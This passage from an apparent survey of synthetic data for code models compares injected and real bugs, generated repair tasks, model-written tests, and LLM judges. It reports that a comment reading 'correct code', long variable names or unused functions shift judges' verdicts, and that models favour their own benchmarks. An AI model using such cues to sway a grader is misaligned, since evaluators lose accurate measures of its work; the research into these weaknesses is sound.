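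The assumed false-alarm rate is close to what He and colleagues observed. Their test set for misused variables contained 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. A detector trained only on injected bugs had a precision of 3.4% and a recall of 35.4%, so it flagged about 5.4% of the correct functions. Bugs may be even rarer in real code. He and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the ratio at one buggy program to 2,000 correct ones, at which the hypothetical detector with 90% recall would have a precision below 1%.

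### Training in two phases

The remedy that He and colleagues propose uses injected bugs first and real ones afterwards. For misused variables, the detector first learned from 147,409 injected bugs and as many correct functions. It then trained on 626 real bugs, which the researchers had extracted from the history of public repositories, together with 118,888 correct functions. They compared this with four alternatives on repositories that the detector had not seen:

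| Training (precision / recall, in percent) | Wrong variable | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.4 / 35.4 | 9.7 / 49.1 |
| Real bugs only | 0 / 0 | 47.7 / 25.9 |
| Injected and real bugs mixed together | 5.7 / 24.1 | 13.0 / 41.6 |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs at realistic proportions | 35.6 / 6.3 | 26.9 / 5.9 |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs at realistic proportions | 64.8 / 13.7 | 52.3 / 44.0 |

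For misused variables, training on injected bugs alone produced about 3,470 warnings, of which 119 were correct. Two-phase training with real bugs produced 71, of which 46 were correct. A developer could realistically read 71 warnings, but this detector misses 86% of the bugs. Issuing fewer warnings doesn't fully explain the improvement, because average precision, which summarises performance across all warning thresholds, was three to four times as high as with injected bugs alone.

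Realistic proportions can't explain the whole gain either. When the researchers kept the same proportions and only replaced the injected bugs in the later phase with real ones, recall for wrong operators rose from 5.9% to 44.0%. But the 626 real bugs were too few to learn from, and the detector trained only on them labeled every function correct. Mixing all the data also failed, because the injected bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to one.

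Real bugs have regularities of their own, which detectors trained on them can learn. He and colleagues scanned current repositories for wrong operators and checked 100 of the warnings. Only 6 were bugs, while 80 were breaches of coding convention and 14 were false alarms. Most of the warnings concerned comparisons, such as writing `== None` where Python programmers prefer `is None`. Developers had corrected many such comparisons, and the training data included those corrections as bug fixes. For misused variables, 50 of 100 warnings were bugs and another 10 were quality problems, so this detector was about as precise on current code as on the test set.

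Detectors of security vulnerabilities had a similar problem. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection: Are We There Yet?*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) found that the performance of leading detectors fell by more than half in realistic conditions. The training sets contained duplicates and unrealistic proportions of vulnerable code, and the detectors had partly learned irrelevant clues, such as particular function names. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models: How Far Are We?* that even a test made of real vulnerabilities can be unrealistic. They built a new set of real vulnerabilities with more accurate labels and no duplicates. A model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 68% on an older set of real vulnerabilities and 3% on the new one.

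### Making repair tasks for agents

Generated repair tasks have the same format as those in SWE-bench Verified. To make them, developers usually start from a repository whose tests pass, change the code, and keep the change if at least one test now fails. A language model then writes a bug report, typically from the change, a failing test and the test's output.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made 50,137 tasks in this way from 128 Python projects, for about $1,360. They used five methods:

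| Method | What the generator does | Tasks | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Applies a fixed rule, such as removing a loop or changing an operator | 15,641 | 5 |
| Modification | A language model adds a bug to a working function | 17,887 | 3 |
| Rewriting | A language model writes a function again from its header and docstring | 4,173 | 24 |
| Reversed pull request | A language model undoes an old pull request in the current code | 2,344 | 14 |
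| Combination | A program merges several bugs from the same file or module | 10,092 | 11 |

Mutation and modification, which usually change only a few lines, account for two thirds of the tasks. In rewriting, the model tries to write a correct function rather than insert a bug. The attempt becomes a task if it breaks a test, which happened 35% of the time.

*SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) extended mutation, modification and rewriting to more programming languages. The team acknowledges that edits to single functions mostly cause local failures, whereas real bugs often show symptoms far from their cause. It therefore added an agent that picks a plausible reason for a change, such as making the code faster, and rewrites a block so that tests fail elsewhere in the program.

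In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried to collect accidental bugs. They told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to think of a new feature for a project and add it without breaking anything. If tests failed anyway, they used the result as a task. They compared this method, FeatAdd, with BugInstruct, in which they told the same agent to introduce a subtle bug on purpose.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, used developers' own mistakes to train a bug generator:

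1. They started from public collections with more than 134,000 bug fixes, left out every project that appears in SWE-bench Verified, and selected 13,407 fixes from 688 projects.
2. They reversed each fix, so that the repaired file became the input and the patch that brings the bug back became the answer.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on these pairs.
4. They gave the model other working files, applied the patches it wrote, and ran the tests.

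In a stronger variant, SWE-at-Scale+, the 9-billion-parameter model describes the change in words and another model writes the code. The prompt for the other model leaves out that the change should cause a bug, which limits the influence of that model's own habits in writing bugs.

All four projects keep only bugs that a test in the repository already catches. But a repository's tests have usually missed the bugs that users report, and developers add a new test along with the fix. SWE-bench gets its failing tests from these additions. The Qianfan Team warns that existing tests may be unable to confirm the most subtle regressions. Reversing an old pull request partly avoids this problem, because the repository now contains the test that developers wrote after the original bug.

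### Do injected bugs resemble real ones?

Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort bugs from several sources into ten types. SWE-smith's bugs were concentrated in faulty logic and conditions, as expected from small local edits. FeatAdd's were spread more evenly, similarly to those in SWE-bench Verified. Most of BugInstruct's involved outdated stored data or accidental changes to shared data. The BugInstruct prompt had suggested these kinds of fault, so their distribution reflects the prompt more than it reflects how software breaks.

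Bugs of the same type can still look very different in a repository. A FeatAdd change averages 4,376 tokens across 4.2 files, compared with 394 tokens and 1.2 files for a patch in SWE-bench Verified. About half of the lines added in FeatAdd changes are documentation, and about half of the files are new. An agent practising on FeatAdd tasks has to find a fault inside a large recent change, while the typical SWE-bench Verified issue needs a small repair.

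Some FeatAdd tasks aren't bugs. In Faker, a library that produces fake data for testing, the agent added a module for technology terms. This broke a test that compares the list of modules with a fixed list, and the generated report describes the new module as an error. A developer who wanted the feature would have updated the list, but an agent can pass this task only by hiding or removing the module. Similarly, a test for Pygments, a library that colours code, failed because the agent had improved the colour contrast. The test's failure message contains congratulations and an instruction to run an update script. The labelling model filed this case under faults in copying or sharing data, which also casts some doubt on the comparison of bug types.

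MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Students*, compared injected bugs with the errors of beginners. They asked GPT-4 to add bugs to short Java programs and classified the results with a list of 18 mistakes from a study of students' code:

| Prompt | Bugs outside the list | Mismatched brackets |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 68.8% | 4.8% |
| List of students' mistakes | 6.4% | 13.6% |
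| List with frequencies | 9.6% | 17.6% |
| Students' own code | – | 33.1% |

Without guidance, GPT-4 favoured logic errors and off-by-one errors, in which a loop runs one step too many or too few. The 68.8% figure exaggerates the difference because the list was not meant to cover every mistake. For example, it omits off-by-one errors, although students make them often enough that MacNeil and colleagues used a separate study of them. The figures for mismatched brackets don't have this problem. Even when the prompt gave exact frequencies, GPT-4 got only about halfway to the students' rate of mismatched brackets.

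Chen and colleagues report that their generator covers a more balanced range of bug types than earlier methods. They had balanced the types in their training data as far as the available fixes allowed, but a balanced range isn't necessarily realistic. Suppose that 60% of real bugs are logic errors, 30% are interface errors and 10% involve stored data. A generator that produces equal numbers of each is as varied as possible, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence of real bugs from its output is 0.29 bits. For a generator that produces them in shares of 70%, 25% and 5%, the divergence is only 0.05 bits, even though its output is less varied than real bugs.

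### What training on generated tasks gains

Agents trained on generated tasks get better at fixing real issues. Yang and colleagues trained SWE-agent-LM-32B, the student model in the earlier comparison of agents, on 5,016 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful sessions with SWE-smith tasks. The training raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. This is strong evidence that generated tasks are useful, because the benchmark's issues all came from real projects, none of which were in the training set.

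Whether realistic bugs make better training tasks is much less clear. Yang and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of sessions from four bug-creation methods. Reversed pull requests gave the best score (9.2%), but rewriting (8.8%) and mutation (8.6%) were well within the margin of error. Only modification, where a model adds a bug on purpose, was clearly behind (5.7%). Replacing the original issue texts with generated ones lowered the score by just 0.1 points.

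Sonwane and colleagues made a similar comparison with larger models. They first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 sessions from two sources: SWE-smith tasks, and tasks made by reversing human commits. They then continued with about 1,200 sessions from one source at a time:

| Additional training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| More reversed human commits | 50.7% |
| More SWE-smith tasks | 50.5% |
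| BugInstruct (deliberate bugs) | 49.9% |
| FeatAdd (accidental bugs) | 51.9% |

They conclude that accidental bugs are better training material because they are more like human ones. But FeatAdd leads the reversed human commits by only 1.2 points, and each score is the average of three runs. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) measured in *SERA* how much such scores vary when only the random seed changes, and found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points. They advise scepticism about gains below 2 to 3 points from three runs. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same FeatAdd sessions lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

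Shen and colleagues also showed that training doesn't require injected bugs. Their method works on any repository, with or without tests:

1. Tell a teacher model that there is a bug of some general kind related to a randomly chosen function, although nobody has put one there. The teacher then changes something, often by tidying the code or its documentation.
2. Have the teacher write a description of the change, in the format of an example from SWE-bench Verified.
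3. Give the teacher only this description and the original code, and ask it to make the change again.
4. Measure what share of the changed lines in the original patch also appears in the new one.

Qwen3-32B improved from 24.4% to 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified after training on such sessions. Sessions with no matching lines were about as useful as sessions that reproduced the whole patch. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.066$), though with so few runs the test could have missed a small effect.

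With the same teacher and the same number of sessions, this method beat SWE-smith by 30.0% to 25.3%. It nearly matched the data that Sonwane and colleagues used for their initial training (48.5% against 49.9%), with about 9% fewer sessions. SWE-smith's result is surprisingly low, barely above the untrained Qwen3 model's 24.4%. A Qwen2.5 model trained on the same data reached 32.6% under similar conditions. Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith's makers unintentionally tuned it to the older model. Qwen3 may also have had less to gain, because it could already use an agent's tools more reliably.

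The teacher's sessions seem to matter more than the bugs. When Shen and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning and left only its tool calls, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%. Sonwane and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved more of their tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but a student trained on GPT-5's sessions, which contained very little explanation of what the model was doing, scored only 31.4%. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a session with a wrong answer can teach useful skills, such as turning a request into an edit in the right place. If so, much of what these students learn doesn't require realistic bugs.

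However, the format of the tasks can affect a model's habits. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on tasks with generated bug reports tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A student trained on tasks that showed the source code and output of a failing test did so in only 127. The failing test had made reproduction unnecessary in training, so the second student learned to skip a step that is often needed with real bug reports.

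Training on data from the project being tested also helps. After training on 8,000 generated sessions from Django, a web framework, Shen and colleagues' model solved 52.2% of the Django issues in the benchmark, compared with 45.6% for a model trained on 10,000 sessions from other projects. The first model was trained on code with Django's names and structure, though the bugs were no more realistic. The result fits Hindle and colleagues' finding that every project has its own local patterns.

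### When generated bugs look more real than real ones

To test how realistic SWE-at-Scale's bugs were, Chen and colleagues showed three software engineers, each with at least three years' experience, pairs of bugs with their descriptions and patches. One bug in each pair was generated and the other was a real one from SWE-bench Verified. The engineers picked the one they would be more likely to meet in real development. The majority chose the generated bug in 55.9% of comparisons for the basic version of SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. The best result for SWE-smith's rewriting method was 51.8%.

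A generator that matched real bugs perfectly would win 50% of the time on average, so 61.2% is a departure from the real distribution. One possible reason is that the generated bugs are more *typical* than real ones. Suppose that 22% of real bugs look odd, and that raters always prefer a typical-looking bug to an odd one and otherwise guess. A generator that produces only typical-looking bugs then wins every comparison with an odd bug and half of the others:

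$$0.22 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.78 = 0.61.$$

This generator would get almost the same rating as SWE-at-Scale+ while missing more than a fifth of real bugs, which is the failure described in the coverage claim. The bug descriptions may also have influenced the raters. A language model wrote the descriptions of the generated bugs, and a tidy description could make an ordinary bug seem more familiar. Showing raters only the patches would test this.

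SWE-at-Scale produces a wider range of bugs than a prompted general model. Chen and colleagues took 200 samples for each of 50 files and measured the entropy of the bug types within each file. The average entropy was 2.06 bits for SWE-at-Scale, equivalent to about four equally common types, and 1.22 bits, or just over two types, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the modification method. Among usable patches, 88% of SWE-at-Scale's were unique, compared with 62% of DeepSeek's.

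Their claim that diversity keeps growing with more samples is less well supported. Entropy rose from 0.58 bits with five samples per file to 2.06 with 200, but a handful of bugs can't show much variety even if the generator can produce many kinds. The same problem affects their finding that diversity falls at high sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, fewer than a quarter of the ten samples per file were usable, which leaves two or three bugs per file. The entropy of two bugs can't exceed 1 bit.

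### Hard bugs and familiar bugs

SWE-at-Scale's tasks are much harder for current models than those in SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues report these shares of tasks solved:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

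Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of quality and point out that the harder tasks approach those that human experts designed for another benchmark, DeepSWE. But OpenAI found evidence that models have seen the fixes for the real issues, which may partly explain why those issues are easier. A generated task can also be hard because it is flawed, for example if its description leaves out something the tests require. Chen and colleagues screened out trivial changes, but that check would not remove unsolvable tasks. They also did not train an agent on their tasks, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments, harder tasks were not consistently better for training.

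A generator can also produce bugs that are difficult but unrealistic. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a language model change only the statements to which a code model paid the least attention. An automated repair tool fixed 28% of the resulting Java bugs, compared with 36% and 49% of those from two other injectors. A model's attention doesn't determine where developers' bugs occur, so the lower score doesn't mean that the tool is worse at repairing them.

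A measured repair rate may also depend on whether the solver made the bugs itself. Chen and colleagues had three models inject bugs into the same set of files by modification and by rewriting, then gave the tasks to several solvers:

| Bugs made by | Modification, solved by GPT-5.4-mini | Modification, solved by GLM-5.3-Flash | Modification, solved by Qwen3.8-Flash | Rewriting, solved by GPT-5.4-mini |
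|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.0% | 59.1% | 66.8% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.8% | 57.8% | 64.0% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2% | 51.6% | 64.9% | 38.5% |

With modification, GPT-5.4-mini solved 56.0% of its own bugs and far fewer of the others. Its bugs were only slightly easier for GLM and Qwen3.8-Flash, so they can't simply have been easy for everyone. The bug reports can't explain the advantage either, because no solver received a report it had written. Perhaps a model that deliberately adds a subtle bug makes a choice it can later guess.

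GPT-5.4-mini had no such advantage with rewriting, where it solved more of Qwen3.5-9B's bugs than of its own. Rewriting bugs come from something the model overlooked or misunderstood, and the same gap might make them harder for that model to repair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only other model that both made and solved bugs, had no clear advantage with either method. It solved 79.9% of its own modification bugs, compared with 75.2% and 77.8% of those made by the other two models. With rewriting, it solved 67.8% of its own bugs, compared with 60.7% and 70.9% of the other models' bugs.

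These comparisons are limited because the task sets differ. Each model had up to five attempts per file, and a file counted only if an attempt broke a test, so the models' tasks may come from different files. A fairer test would compare the solvers only on functions where all three models had produced a working bug. Until someone runs that test, a developer who evaluates a repair agent on injected bugs would do well to generate them with a different model from the one the agent uses.

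## Tests, judges and problems written by models

Bugs are only one part of a benchmark that a generator can supply. A model can also write the problem or the tests that decide whether an answer is correct, or it can grade the answers itself as a judge. Who benefits from an error depends on where it occurs:

| Part | Error | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Topics and wording that suit the generator | The generator and closely related models |
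| Tests | No test exposes a certain fault | Every model that makes this fault, often including the generator |
| Tests | The expected answer is wrong | Models that make the same mistake, while correct programs fail |
| Judge | A preference for code that looks a certain way | Whoever writes code that looks like that |

### Tests with a blind spot

Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct value in a list, and a model writes a program that sorts the list from largest to smallest and returns the second item. For `[3, 9, 5]` the program correctly returns 5, but for `[9, 9, 5]` it returns 9 instead of 5. If the same model writes the tests, it may leave out lists with repeated values, and the faulty program passes. It may also include `[9, 9, 5]` with 9 as the expected answer, in which case the faulty program passes and a correct one fails.

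The missing test alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose models A and B each solve 100 problems, and A often mishandles repeated values. A also writes the tests, which never contain repeated values but catch 80% of all other faults:

| Programs out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong only for repeated values | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong in other ways | 20 | 30 |
| Pass A's tests | 84 | 76 |
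| Pass once the tests include repeated values | 64 | 71 |

If a share $c$ of a model's programs is correct and the tests miss a share $m$ of the wrong ones, its measured pass@1 is $c + (1-c)m$. Tests written by model A miss 60% of A's own wrong programs but only 31% of model B's, so A's measured pass@1 is 8 points higher than B's, although its true pass@1 is 5 points lower.

### Model errors cluster

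Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, compared faulty programs written by people and by models. They mapped the error patterns with principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. The models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors varied widely. Tests built mainly from model-generated data missed a far larger share of the faults in human code than in model code.

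Such tests also miss many model errors, so they are a problem even for a benchmark that only models take. LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest problems described in the section on self-training, uses models to help generate its test inputs. Ma and colleagues took generated solutions that had passed its tests and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. There, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones failed the site's private tests. At that rate, a model that scored 30% on hard problems would have correctly solved 18%.

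To measure test quality more systematically, the researchers collected 1,840 recent contest problems, with an average of 37 incorrect human submissions each. They used two measures. The *detection rate* is the share of incorrect submissions that fail at least one test. *Verifier accuracy*, which is stricter, is the share of problems for which the tests catch every known incorrect submission.

The researchers first asked three open models to write 50 complete tests per problem, including the expected answers. Most of these tests were invalid when checked against a correct solution. The rest often detected fewer than 60% of the incorrect submissions, and verifier accuracy was below 10%. The models' own solutions passed these tests much more often than they passed the official tests from the contest site AtCoder. This shows that the generated tests were weak. To show that they were also biased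 towards solutions from the model that wrote them, the researchers would have to compare how often other models' solutions passed the same tests.

A common alternative is to have a model supply only the inputs and to get the expected answers by running a correct solution. This prevents wrong answers but not missing tests, and adding more inputs helps less and less because similar inputs expose the same faults. Ma and colleagues describe this with an approximation. If each test detects a given fault with probability $p$, and the average correlation between tests is $\rho$, then $n$ tests are worth only about

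$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and the detection rate is about $1-(1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}$. With $p = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.05$, 50 tests detect 70% of faults and 1,000 tests detect 80%. The limit is 81%, however many tests there are. If the tests were independent, 50 would detect 98%.

### Tests based on human mistakes

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose is called SAGA. It gives a model two kinds of human material for each problem:

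1. Ten correct solutions by different people. The model looks for the special cases they guard against, such as extreme values.
2. Pairs of submissions by one person, consisting of a correct solution and the last failed attempt before it. The model looks for inputs on which the two behave differently.

The model then writes scripts that produce test inputs, along with code that checks whether the inputs obey the rules of the problem. A correct solution supplies the expected answers. The researchers compared SAGA with other methods on 270 problems, using 50 tests per problem and the same model, DeepSeek-V3:

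| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and answers (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Program varies existing inputs (EvalPlus) | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, answers from a correct solution | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA with correct human solutions only | 88.0% | 26.1% |
| SAGA with failed and corrected pairs only | 88.2% | 26.7% |
| SAGA with both | 90.6% | 32.6% |

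Even SAGA's tests let through at least one incorrect submission on two thirds of the problems. Its scores may also be too high, because it learns from failed submissions and is scored using failed submissions to the same problems. But the version that saw only correct solutions also beat every method without SAGA by a wide margin, so this overlap can't explain most of the gain.

On 101 problems shared with LiveCodeBench, SAGA's tests detected 93.4% of the incorrect submissions, compared with 78.9% for the original tests. With SAGA's tests, the average pass@1 of the evaluated models fell by about a tenth, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking.

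Using several generators also helps, even without human solutions. For Codeforces problems, the researchers mixed random tests from DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Verifier accuracy, averaged over test suites of up to 50 tests, was 20% for DeepSeek's tests, 17% for Qwen's and 26% for the mixture. The two models apparently miss partly different cases.

Human-written tests can be weak. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects. For 26 of its 230 Java problems, a function that did nothing or only returned a fixed value such as zero passed all the tests. Developers should try all tests, whoever wrote them, on programs known to be wrong.

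### Judges that prefer generated code

Where no tests exist, developers often ask a model whether a program is correct. Crupi and colleagues had eight models from 2023 and 2024 judge 2,686 Java and Python functions, most written by the same eight models and the rest by people. Each judge saw a description, a signature and one function. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the results of CoderEval's tests, after removing problems whose tests were useless.

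A judge's bias score is the share of functions it accepted minus the share that passed the tests. For Java, the average score across the eight judges was between +0.32 and +0.42 for each model's code, and −0.37 for human code. The judges therefore seem to overrate generated code and underrate human code.

However, the score exaggerates the contrast. The researchers had kept only problems whose human solution passed the tests, so all the human functions were correct. A judge could err on these only by rejecting them, which meant its score for them could never be positive. Many of the generated functions were wrong, so a judge had many chances to overrate them.

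Comparing only correct functions is fairer. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, accepted 53% of the human Java functions. It accepted 72% of all Java functions that passed the tests, including the human ones, and the published figures imply a rate of about 80% for the correct generated functions. It also accepted 50% of the functions that failed, so it approved correct human code only slightly more often than faulty generated code.

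Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in the problems covered. The human functions cover every problem, while the correct generated functions cover only those that a model could solve, which are probably easier to judge. Human authors may also have relied on helper functions that the judge couldn't see. A cleaner test would compare how often the judge accepts human and generated solutions, using only problems for which both pass.

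The judges showed almost no preference for their own code over that of other models. Only GPT-4 Turbo rated its own functions significantly higher, and the effect size was negligible. Keeping models from judging their own code would therefore have done little to prevent unfairly low ratings of the human code in this study, because every other judge underrated it too.

Crupi and colleagues also tested whether correct verdicts came from understanding the code. They took functions that both GPT models had rightly accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a small injected bug and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable or a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. But it also rejected 36% of the harmless Python versions and 21% of the Java ones, so some of its success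 with the bugs came from rejecting altered code in general. It had earlier accepted 50% of faulty Java functions, which also suggests that simple injected bugs are easier to spot than the mistakes models make themselves.

### Is predictability the reason?

Crupi and colleagues suggest that judges underrate human code because it is less natural to them. This fits the earlier finding that human code has a less predictable structure than generated code. But they did not measure whether the judges' verdicts correlated with how predictable the code was, and another study offers evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

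In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether superficial changes affect a judge's verdict. They collected human solutions to beginners' contest problems in five languages, with 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs per language, and removed all comments. Then they made changes that left the programs' behaviour intact and asked six models whether each program was correct. GPT-4o gave these verdicts on the Python programs:

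| Change | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| A comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| A comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

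Random 24-letter names made GPT-4o more likely to accept a program. Across all judges and languages, random names made verdicts more favourable in 80% of cases. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, single-letter names made verdicts less favourable, but from two letters upwards, verdicts became more favourable as the names got longer. If judges simply preferred predictable text, random names should have made verdicts less favourable, because they are about as unpredictable as names can be.

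Moon and colleagues suspect that the judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication. The judges may also accept programs by default when they can't follow them. Renaming variables leaves a program's structure unchanged, so predictability could still matter in other ways. Researchers could test this by measuring how predictable several correct solutions to each problem are to the judge, then checking whether it accepts the more predictable ones more often.

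These cues overlap with the habits of generators. A model that writes long variable names or confident comments might get better grades from a judge than an equally good model that doesn't. Length could help or hurt generated code. Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs after eight unused functions were added to them, up from 37%. A preference for long code would favour human functions over the short ones that models wrote from docstrings alone.

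Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict made it less sensitive to the changes. For wrong programs, the average shift in Gemini's accuracy fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, and for correct ones from 5.2 to 4.2. But its accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Deleting comments before judging would remove four of the six cues, and running real tests avoids all six.

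### Do models do better on their own problems?

The clearest measurements of whether models do better on tests they wrote themselves come from outside programming. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each generate a benchmark in mathematics and another in language understanding, then tested all seven on every benchmark. They divided each score by the average score on the same benchmark to allow for differences in difficulty, and compared each model's relative score on its own benchmark with its relative score on a human-written one.

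On average, the models' relative scores were 0.10 higher on their own mathematics problems and 0.06 higher on their own language problems. A model that was average on the human benchmark would therefore appear 10% better than average on its own mathematics problems. Some of the human benchmarks were also biased, because certain models had apparently seen the problems in training.

Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately, for example by having a model supply the answers to human-written questions:

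| Increase in relative score | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topics that suit the model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Familiar wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers account for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. They should matter less in programming, where a benchmark's author can get the expected answers by running code. If the other two effects were as large for code as for mathematics, a generator would gain a few percent on its own problems, which is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement for code.

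The researchers brought the advantage close to zero by combining several generators, which reworded each other's questions and used each other's answers to correct their own. This also raised the correlation between model scores on the generated benchmarks and on human-written ones from 0.655 to 0.833.

Using one model as both author and judge makes matters worse. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four less widely used languages, translate all the texts into English and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average. The researchers compared the rank that each model gave itself with the ranks it got from the other two:

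| Places gained, out of three ranks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, independent program grades | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model writes the texts and grades | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The one exception was Gemini, which had no advantage on Kurdish, where the researchers think its texts were more varied. They traced much of the bias to repetitive writing, since each model's texts resembled one another even when the topics differed. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it. The same might happen in programming languages for which a model has little training data, but the study did not test this.

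### CRUXEval and AutoCodeBench

Two well-known code benchmarks consist of problems written by a model and test that model along with others. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can trace short Python functions. In one task the model predicts a function's output, and in the other it finds an input that produces a given output. Code Llama 34B, prompted with the names of 69 standard library functions, wrote all the functions and inputs. The researchers ran the code to get the correct outputs, removed functions that needed difficult arithmetic or many steps, and picked 800 at random.

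Other models outperformed Code Llama on functions it had written. GPT-4 solved 67% of the input tasks and 63% of the output tasks, compared with 47% and about 42 to 44% for Code Llama. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, a model of similar size to Code Llama, was also significantly better at predicting outputs. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that StarCoder 2 was significantly better at predicting outputs too, but its lead over Code Llama on input tasks was within the margin of error.

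These results rule out an advantage large enough to put Code Llama on top, but an advantage of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Gu and colleagues list reliance on a single generator among the benchmark's limitations.

CRUXEval also found that the gains two models made on HumanEval by training on generated data did not carry over to a task in a different format. Phi-1, trained on textbooks and exercises from GPT-3.5, beat most larger models on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama trained further on data from GPT models, scored about 20 points higher than Code Llama on HumanEval but no better on CRUXEval.

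Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, built 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages without human annotators. Their method works backwards from a solution:

1. DeepSeek-V3 turns a code snippet from GitHub into a complete program and writes test inputs for it.
2. A sandbox runs the program to get the expected outputs.
3. DeepSeek-V3 writes a problem description to match the program and its tests.
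4. A weaker DeepSeek model tries each problem ten times, and the researchers discard those it always solves.
5. A third model, DeepSeek-R1, looks for mismatches between descriptions and tests.

Because the description comes last, the program is correct by definition. The main risk is that the description leaves out something the tests require. Chou and colleagues found that models often did this, for example by not naming the function that the tests call. A model that fills such a gap in the same way as DeepSeek-V3 has an advantage. Of the finished problems, 25% were solved by no model, and it is hard to tell from the scores how many of these are difficult and how many are faulty.

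Claude Opus 4 ranked first, with 52.4%. DeepSeek-V3 was third among the models tested without extended reasoning, with 48.1%, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 48.0%. If the method gave DeepSeek-V3 an advantage of even a fifth of a point, that would account for its lead over GPT-4.1. But the method could also put DeepSeek models at a disadvantage, because the fourth step removes problems that one of them finds easy. The ranking alone can't separate the two effects.

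### Keeping the generator apart

The simplest safeguard is to leave the generator out of the ranking. The ranking may also have to exclude closely related models, including those trained on the generator's output, such as the CodeAlchemy models tested on DevEval.

Leaving out every related model may be impractical, because the strongest generators are often the models that people most want to compare. Researchers can instead build two benchmarks by the same method with unrelated generators, A and B, and test both models on both. If $s_{AB}$ is A's score on the problems written by B, then

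$$(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) - (s_{BA} - s_{BB})$$

is the sum of the two models' advantages on their own problems, assuming that any difference in difficulty affects both models equally. Suppose A scores 70% on its own problems and 60% on B's, while B scores 62% on A's problems and 60% on its own. A's problems are easier for both models, but A gains 10 points from them and B only 2, so the two advantages add up to 8 points.

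The comparison can't show how much of the 8 points comes from each model. The split may be uneven, as in the previous section, where only one of two models was clearly better at repairing its own injected bugs. Adding human-written problems shows how much each model gains, provided neither has seen them in training.

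## Evaluating models in generated codebases

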